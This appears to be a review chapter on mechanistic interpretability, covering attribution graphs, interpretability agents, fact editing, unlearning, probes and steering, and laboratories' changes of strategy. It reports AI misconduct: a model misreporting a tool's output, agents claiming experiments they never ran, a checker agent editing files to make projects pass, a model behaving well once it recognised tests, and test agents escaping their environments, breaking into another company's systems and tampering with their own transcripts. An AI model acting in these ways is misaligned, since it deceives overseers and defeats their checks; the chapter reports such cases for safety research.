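In February 2026, Anthropic used attribution graphs on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, before its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that an automated audit had found that Claude sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned. In one test, the tool gave 492 as the answer to a mathematics problem, but Claude told the user that the tool had returned 491, which was the correct answer. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether Claude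 meant to deceive.

The graph had two competing paths. One led from the tool's output to 492. The stronger one led to 491 from the user's question, where Claude had computed that answer before calling the tool. Anthropic concluded that the wrong report came from attending to this earlier result and not from an intention to deceive. Anthropic could trace where the model attended because the graphs followed Kamath and colleagues' approach.

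However, deception features became active after Claude had written 491, and a tool that translates activations into text described the response as deceptive. Anthropic infers that the model recognised the mismatch afterwards. The graph shows a plausible origin for the number, but not why Claude let the false statement stand. The system card reports no intervention on the two paths to confirm that origin.

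## AI agents that explain circuits

Attribution graphs cut the work of explaining one prompt to a few hours of reading, labelling and testing by a trained person. Researchers are now trying to pass this work to AI agents, language models that can write code, run it and choose the next step from the results. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago calls the field a "dream problem for research agents". The experiments need only a model and some computing power, and an ablation can often show whether a claim is true.

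### A benchmark with known answers

Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench to measure how well agents explain a circuit that someone else has found. The agent receives the circuit's components and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must say what each component does and what task the model performs.

The circuits come from InterpBench, whose small transformers were trained to follow known programs, so the program determines the correct explanation of each component. Khan and colleagues left out the indirect object task because an agent might remember the published answer. That left 84 circuits with 163 components in total. The researchers described each component by hand and gave it one of five labels.

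| Label | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Turns the value at each position into another value | MLP block | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP block | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects whether a token has some property | MLP block | 15 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

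### One component through the loop

Their agent is called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), and it can use any of several language models. One of its circuits computes the running fraction of "x" tokens, the program used earlier to illustrate Tracr. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE analysed the circuit's MLP block as follows:

1. **Observe.** The agent wrote code to record the block's output for different letters. The outputs for "x" and for other letters were about 2.65 apart, while those for the other letters were at most 0.07 apart.
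2. **Hypothesise.** It proposed that the block signals whether the current token is "x".
3. **Validate.** It gave an "x" the output that the block produces for another letter, and then did the reverse. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 means that the patch changed the answer as much as changing the letter would.
4. **Explain.** It labelled the block an indicator, which is correct, and described its role in one sentence.

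If a test refutes a hypothesis, the agent proposes another. After three failures, it keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation and moves on to the next component. It sees the five labels only after it has analysed every component, so they can't influence its hypotheses.

The attention head in the same circuit was harder to explain. According to one description, it attends preferentially to "x" tokens, but it actually attends equally to every token so far. The difference matters because a head that attended only to "x" tokens would average a row of ones and output a fraction of 1. One plan for testing the head was to ablate it and see whether the fractions changed. A change would show that the circuit needs the head, but not which description is right.

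### How four models scored

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component labels correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task descriptions correct | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
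| Model fees per circuit | $0.92 | $1.76 | $0.40 | Run locally |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two grades. Both judges were also among the four models being compared. Each gave its own task descriptions slightly higher grades than the other judge did, but they ranked the four models in the same order. Two people also graded 68 component descriptions without knowing which model had written them. They agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.83) and nearly as closely with the model judges (0.76). People also graded the test plans for 17 components, but agreed much less about those.

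Labeling every MLP block a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would get 64% of the labels right without any experiments, which makes the label scores look less impressive.

The task scores are weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit, because it could often guess the task from the five examples. Khan and colleagues even tell the agent to trust the examples over its own findings when they conflict. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model but without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did. But it ran a causal test in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model it was supposed to explain.

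The component descriptions are therefore the most informative measure, and on these no model scored above 0.59.

### Where the loop breaks down

The agent made more mistakes when designing and running tests than when forming hypotheses. For 16 of the 17 components that a researcher checked, each of the three stronger models proposed a hypothesis that its observations fully supported.

For example, one circuit flags words typical of spam, and its MLP block recognises those words one at a time. An agent proposed that the block combines information from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the block, ablate one neuron and look for a drop in performance, but this would not have tested its claim about earlier tokens.

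GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Agents often got array shapes wrong, misused the interpretability library or miscounted positions because of the beginning-of-text token. Better tools might prevent many of these errors even without a better model.

Testing improved the final descriptions only modestly. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, the description score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with Claude and from 0.59 to 0.53 with Gemini. With the other two models it fell by 0.01. Most of the agents' score thus came from their first hypotheses. Those hypotheses still need testing, because a reader can't tell from the wording which ones are correct.

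### An arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit in an ordinary language model, the one Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers, as in "A+B+C=". Siddarth Mamidanna and colleagues had found this circuit in 2025. Attention heads in the middle layers carry the numbers to the last token, where later parts of the model compute the sum.

Four of the ten components in the test were traps: their outputs seem to point towards the right answer, but removing any one of them hardly affects accuracy. Khan and colleagues worked out the correct roles themselves through ablations and patches on 99 prompts. Three people then graded the agents' descriptions by majority vote.

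| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's analysis of one attention head shows how ablation can correct a guess based on what a head attends to. The head attends mostly to the third number, so Claude first guessed that it was a main route for that number. Ablating the head had no effect, which refuted the guess. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and ablated it together with two stronger heads that carry the same number. Accuracy fell further than when only the two stronger heads were ablated. In the researchers' own version of the test, accuracy was 41% with those two ablated and 12% with all three. Backup heads had also complicated Wang and colleagues' ablations in GPT-2 small.

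Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark but did by far the worst on this test. It often treated a component whose output resembled the answer as a cause of the answer. The MLP block in layer 31 is easy to mistake for a cause in this way, because its output favours the right answer more strongly than that of any other MLP block in the test. Yet removing it lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

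Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's reversal suggests that scores on small artificial circuits predict performance on real ones poorly. People gave the agents the list of components, so the test doesn't show that the agents could have found the circuit themselves.

### When the agent already knows the answer

Another test is whether agents can reproduce published explanations of real circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this with six published analyses, including those of the indirect object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, made about 14 tool calls per component. It often matched the experts' explanations, but so did a simpler system that gave the same model one fixed batch of results and asked for an answer. Letting the agent choose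 its own experiments did not consistently improve the explanations.

The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the indirect object circuit, without giving it experimental results. Claude listed the main classes of heads, their roles and nearly all the right layer and head numbers, though it added two heads to the duplicate token class that Wang and colleagues had not put there. During the experiments, Claude had never said it recognised the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the published terms, so the memorisation would have been easy to miss.

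To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled copies. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mix was scrambled, so the agent did use the evidence. At lower levels accuracy barely changed, either because Claude could still detect the pattern or because it remembered the answer.

The published answers can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, and on 150 samples of ordinary text the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Grading the agent on whether it agrees with the experts would count its finding as an error.

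Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They define the distance between heads h₁ and h₂ as

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ · (d_QK + d_OV),

where d_QK is the change in predictions after swapping the weights that decide where the heads attend, and d_OV is the change after swapping the weights that decide what they copy. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

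s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Here a is the head's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.5. On five tasks, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.21 for the experts' groupings, from −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's, and from −0.28 to −0.18 for random ones. The test can identify which runs are better, but a group of similar heads could still have the wrong description.

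### Agents that read attribution graphs

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated the reading of attribution graphs, including the grouping of features that Ameisen and colleagues did by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, they gave a language model the feature descriptions and asked it to group them. On prompts like the one about Dallas, the model produced a group for the middle step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 cases. By automated measures, its groups were as easy to interpret as those made by people. The researchers also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had a language model flag the ones worth examining by hand.

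Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) presented *Circuit Oracle* at two workshops of the machine learning conference ICML. It uses a team of agents to answer a question about a model by following the graph's connections. In one task, the agents look for spurious features in the circuit of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. People did a similar job in SHIFT when they looked for gender features in a profession classifier. In another task, the agents try to uncover knowledge that a model has been fine-tuned to hide. On both tasks, Circuit Oracle matched or outperformed specialised methods that don't use the graph.

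Matching those methods shows that agents can get useful answers from a graph, but not that the graph is worth building. Evidence on activation oracles, interpretability tools that describe a model's activations in words, is also discouraging. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that they gave interpretability agents no clear gains.

### Newer models on a smaller job

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than these circuit tests did, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but on a smaller task. An agent is given a concept, such as "Portuguese text", and must find the feature that best matches it among the 131,072 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The agent writes test sentences, checks which features activate and submits one feature.

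| Measure | Best agent | Feature chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the concept from similar text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steers the model's writing towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall, including how strongly the feature responds | 65.8 | 85.6 |

Agents found features that detect a concept almost as well as the features experts chose, but the agents' features were much less effective at changing what the model writes. An agent that tested only detection would overrate its result.

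The agents also misread their measurements. In a search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 submitted one that responded more strongly to the English control sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). The same model did better in a search for a cat feature, where it rejected a candidate that responded to "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter" because it correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat". More capable models generally scored higher, so such misreadings may become rarer.

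A second study of single features, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), gives weak evidence that repeated testing and revision improve an agent's explanations. A revised explanation ranked above the agent's first one for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model. However, the study compared each first explanation with up to four revisions. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time.

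### Checking what the agents did

In his talk, Tan argues that by 2025 the bottleneck had become reviewing and trusting agents' work, rather than getting them to run experiments. Some agents reported running ablations that were not in their code. To validate a circuit, one agent only checked whether each component was on the list it had been given.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), from Tan's group, describes MechEvalAgent, an agent that reviews research projects by reading the report and code, rerunning the experiments and testing the findings on new data or models. The group applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had at least one inconsistency, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. One agent wrote that its results strongly supported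 its account of the indirect object circuit, although the circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Another tested a circuit on only the first 20 examples and did not report this.

MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes to check a project done by an agent and about an hour to check one done by people. Human reviewers using the same checklist took an average of 2.2 hours per project, and often more than three hours when people had written the code. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 problems that the reviewers found, and 51 that they missed. A version that could read the code but not run it agreed with the reviewers far less often.

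The checker's own work also has to be checked, because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass, which its instructions forbade. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked every change, but it still occasionally altered the code it was supposed to copy and rerun. Tan says nobody yet knows how to evaluate such a checker.

### Has the labour gone or moved?

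Agents have made running the experiments very cheap. Running HyVE on all 84 circuits cost about $34 with Gemini and $148 with Claude, or $0.21 and $0.91 per component. Gao and colleagues needed about a researcher-day to explain each of their sparse circuits, though in much more detail. Agents can also take over some tasks entirely, such as grouping the features in a thousand graphs that nobody would have had time to read.

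When someone intends to rely on an explanation, most of the work is now in checking it. At the rate Bai and colleagues measured, a person would need about 185 hours to review 84 projects. A HyVE explanation is smaller than a whole project and should take less time, but Khan and colleagues don't report how long their graders needed. Their graders also had the correct answers. Someone studying a new circuit wouldn't, so they would have to read each test, decide whether it could have refuted the hypothesis, and sometimes design a better one, which is much of what the original researchers did by hand.

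Agents therefore save more labour when people can easily find the doubtful explanations. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers. This would help reviewers find components the agent could not explain, but not components like the attention head in the "x" circuit, where a weak test could support a wrong description.

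## Circuit analysis compared with cheaper methods

Even if an agent can explain a circuit for a dollar or two, people can often change a model's behaviour without one, by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning the model on better examples, or adding a vector to its activations. Circuit analysis is worth the extra work if it makes the change more precise or longer-lasting, or explains something the simpler methods can't. Researchers have studied this longest for edits to single facts.

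### ROME, an edit based on a mechanism

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one fact by changing one weight matrix. For example, it can make GPT-2 XL place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. To decide where to edit, the researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name. In the noisy run, they restored internal values from the clean run and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

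Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

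ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory. A pattern of activity k, the key, identifies the subject, and the product Wk is what the block recalls about it. To find the key for the Space Needle, k\*, the method averages the block's activity over 50 short random texts that end in the name. It then searches for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes its predictions after "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible. The new matrix is

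Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives v\*, so the block now retrieves the new fact. The edit shifts the output for k\* by v\* − Wk\*, and shifts the output for any other key k by that vector multiplied by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*. If this fraction is 0.05 for the Golden Gate Bridge, the block's output for the bridge shifts by a twentieth as much as its output for k\*.

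Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, to test edits. Each statement comes with rewordings, which the edit should also affect, and prompts about similar subjects, whose answers it should not change. The table shows success rates, in percent, on 7,500 of these statements in GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Also when reworded | Right about similar subjects |
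|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the new fact, but the model also applied it to other subjects. Limited fine-tuning reduced this problem, but the model often failed to give the new fact when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well on all three measures, so an edit designed around a hypothesis about the mechanism was more precise than fine-tuning. Fifteen volunteers found the text from ROME's models more consistent with the new fact than text from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. ROME also changes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so the reverse prompt, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", would need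 a separate edit.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers, it worked best on average in the middle ones, where causal tracing had found the largest effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether this match holds for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, causal tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit layers 4–9, yet they successfully change those facts.

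The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J already knew and edited each at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises it from 2% to 97%, the score is 0.95/0.98, or 0.97. If location mattered, edits should score higher at layers where tracing finds more of the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

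Those two percentages overstate the case somewhat. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from its failures there, and tracing had little left to explain. Hase and colleagues' further experiments are better evidence. They tried four editing methods on five versions of the problem, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In these experiments, layer choice explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most clearly when the task was forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt, which nearly repeats the causal tracing set-up and has little practical use.

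Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing still helped by drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But it did not help choose a layer for a particular fact, and some later users skip it. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to models' moral judgements, applies ROME at a software library's default layer without tracing.

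The study covers short English statements, whole MLP layers and models of up to 6 billion parameters. It tests only localisation. Causal tracing finds where information about the answer is present, but doesn't establish what each component does with it.

### Making a fact stay forgotten

Getting a model to give a new answer is easier than permanently removing the old one. Dangerous knowledge that seems to have been removed may come back when a user asks in another format, or when someone retrains the model on a few related examples. Phillip Guo and colleagues tested for both in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). They trained selected parts of several language models to forget or replace facts, using CounterFact and a set of facts about which sport an athlete plays, and compared ways of selecting the parts.

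Some selection methods, including causal tracing, choose components by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues compared these with a method based on the mechanism of recall, which trains only the MLP blocks that look up facts about the subject. Edits to these blocks carried over better to other formats, such as multiple-choice questions, were harder to reverse by retraining, and had fewer side effects. This is likely because some components with a large effect on the output only pass the fact along. Changing those can block the usual route to the answer while leaving the fact available to other routes.

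Like Hase and colleagues, Guo and colleagues found that a component's effect on the output is a poor guide to where to edit. Guo and colleagues' edits improved when they also used knowledge of what the components do. Hase and colleagues checked rewordings, but these were still sentences for the model to complete, so they might not reveal a fact that survives in another format.

The advantage may not extend far beyond simple facts. Earlier research had already described how models look up such facts, so Guo and colleagues knew what to look for. A dangerous skill such as planning a cyberattack may draw on many facts and procedures, with no single lookup stage to edit.

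### Probes, steering vectors and written reasoning

Safety researchers more often want to detect or change a general tendency, such as deception, than a single fact. To detect a tendency, they can use a probe, a simple classifier that needs only labelled examples of the model's activations. To change it, they can use a steering vector, which they typically compute by averaging the activations on prompts that show the tendency and subtracting the average on prompts that don't. They then add this vector to the model's activations, or subtract it, as the model runs. Neither method requires knowing how the model computes its answer.

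*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, March 2025) compared probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the dictionaries behind feature circuits. The team tested how well each detected harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests that were missing from the training data. Linear probes on the raw activations did better. The researchers had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar requests better, because it should rely less on accidental patterns. After these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) adds that SAEs did similarly poorly on unlearning. These tests used features without the connections between them, so they are stronger evidence against SAEs as detectors than against circuits.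 But a circuit built from the same features would also miss whatever the dictionary misses.

Steering has already helped with a real safety audit. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness, and misbehaviour rose to about 8%. That figure is a rough estimate because the vector may also have affected the model in other ways, but the original 0% was clearly misleading. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, uses the case in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) as an example of simple steering working better than more complex methods.

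Researchers have mostly not compared the circuit-based repairs described earlier with such simple methods. SHIFT removed a gender bias from a classifier, but deleting gendered words worked about as well. Goel and colleagues restored most of Haiku's accuracy under harm pressure by steering against one refusal feature, but did not report whether an ordinary steering vector would do the same. Circuits made of whole components are poor targets for precise changes, because ablating one often harms other tasks nearly as much as the task it was found for.

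A circuit can still help explain an incident. When Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result, a probe for deception might well have flagged it, but the attribution graph suggested a cause other than deception, which would need a different fix.

Investigators can also read what a model writes while it works. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring written reasoning had been running, it would have caught the early activity more than a day before the break-in. But written records can be unreliable. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts, and that the agents had looked for ways to edit their own. The investigators found successful tampering, all of it minor,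 in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't examine its activations or trace a circuit afterwards.

Another method translates activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of its information. Agents using this tool did better than baseline methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without seeing that model's training data. The tool also revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so.

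However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward a true description. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and that the describing model could invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods for this reason.

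### Two laboratories change course

DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had turned away from complete reverse-engineering. Arthur Conmy and János Kramár, who had worked on ACDC and AtP\*, co-signed the announcement. The team now starts with a safety problem and picks a "proxy task", such as suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, to get objective feedback on whether the research is helping. It recommends trying prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's reasoning first, and using more complex methods only when those fail.

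Their main argument for proxy tasks comes from their work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately the dictionaries reconstructed activations and how few features they used. Those scores improved, but nobody could say how low the error had to be for the dictionaries to be useful, or for what. The team learned far more from practical tests. The researchers also say that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", a phrase Henry quotes, because those behaviours involve large models, long chains of reasoning and agents acting in complicated environments.

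The team hasn't ruled out circuit analysis or said that everyone should give up on ambitious reverse-engineering. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody expected, and it supports exploratory research that has a time limit and is eventually tested in practice. Nanda is more pessimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, which reports that he thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

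Anthropic's team reported a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of the reasons concern problems that have become more urgent:

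- **Models reveal less in writing.** Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without writing out its reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading activations directly could catch what the text leaves out.
- **Real incidents need explaining.** Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its context led it to do so.

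The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations. For monitoring, it has mostly turned to tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey thinks these methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, though Anthropic already uses monitors based on them.

Some circuit-style work continues in incident investigations. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Lindsey's post, the team looks for the cause of bad behaviour by changing the context, rerunning the model, analysing activations and locating the components involved. AI research agents have made early progress in locating components tied to alignment problems. These investigations start with a question about a specific failure and are much narrower than mapping a whole model.

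Both laboratories' teams have limited time while models improve quickly, and they expect useful results sooner from methods that explain less. Their decisions don't show that circuits can't help with safety.

### The case for full understanding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the opposite in a 2025 essay. He wrote that not understanding one's own creations is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", and hoped for something like a highly accurate MRI of a model before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Full understanding is appealing because it could reveal problems nobody had thought to test for. A probe for deception can miss other dangers that nobody has labelled examples of.

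*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the new approach will prevent such understanding. Researchers now compare interpretability's results with those of methods that skip the extra work of interpreting a model, so the projects that survive will be the ones that perform better, whether or not they explain anything. One reply to DeepMind's post makes the related point that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their discoveries would be used, let alone shown that they would be useful within ten years. Another reply counters that nearly all progress comes from modest, incremental steps. Proxy tasks do help researchers notice when a promising idea is failing, and DeepMind's experience with SAEs suggests they need that help.

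In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an October essay, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire gives a more technical reason for optimism. He argues that researchers gave up too early on reading a network's own neurons. Many came to believe that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons for lack of space, so they train dictionaries to separate the concepts. Cammarata thinks this belief rests largely on misread evidence.

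Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design and weak tools. He reports that with newer design improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of space forced unrelated concepts into the same neurons, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret. Instead, their neurons stood for broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car.

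Cammarata also re-examined a famous circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network can't be using it for storage.

A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B looked at each neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimated that about 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He says that many neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts, but the concepts are connected because the neurons learn by extending an earlier one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy",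 and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy", so someone who saw only the final neuron might think the examples had nothing in common.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could skip training dictionaries and avoid the reconstruction errors that limit attribution graphs. AI agents could study the neurons directly and test their explanations with many experiments. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

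The essay has divided opinion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in it while his company discussed buying or working with Goodfire. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. A loose definition of "related" could make nearly any neuron appear to do one job, especially since the "do it yourself" example allows a connection that is visible only in the neuron's history.

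Earlier results partly support him. Arora and colleagues found small circuits of ordinary neurons that handle subject–verb agreement. But in the small dense model that Korznikov and colleagues tested, descriptions of neurons were not much better than guessing at predicting when those neurons fired. Newer models and better tools might make such descriptions more accurate.

Even if neurons were readable, most of the work of explaining a circuit would remain. Li and Subramani found that the neurons that matter for a task mostly change from one prompt to the next, so an explanation would have to cover thousands of neurons and how they combine. Agents that study circuits still often design tests that can't refute their own hypotheses. Cammarata's approach will matter for interventions if agents can use their accounts of neurons to predict what an edit will do on new prompts, and those edits have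 fewer side effects than a steering vector.
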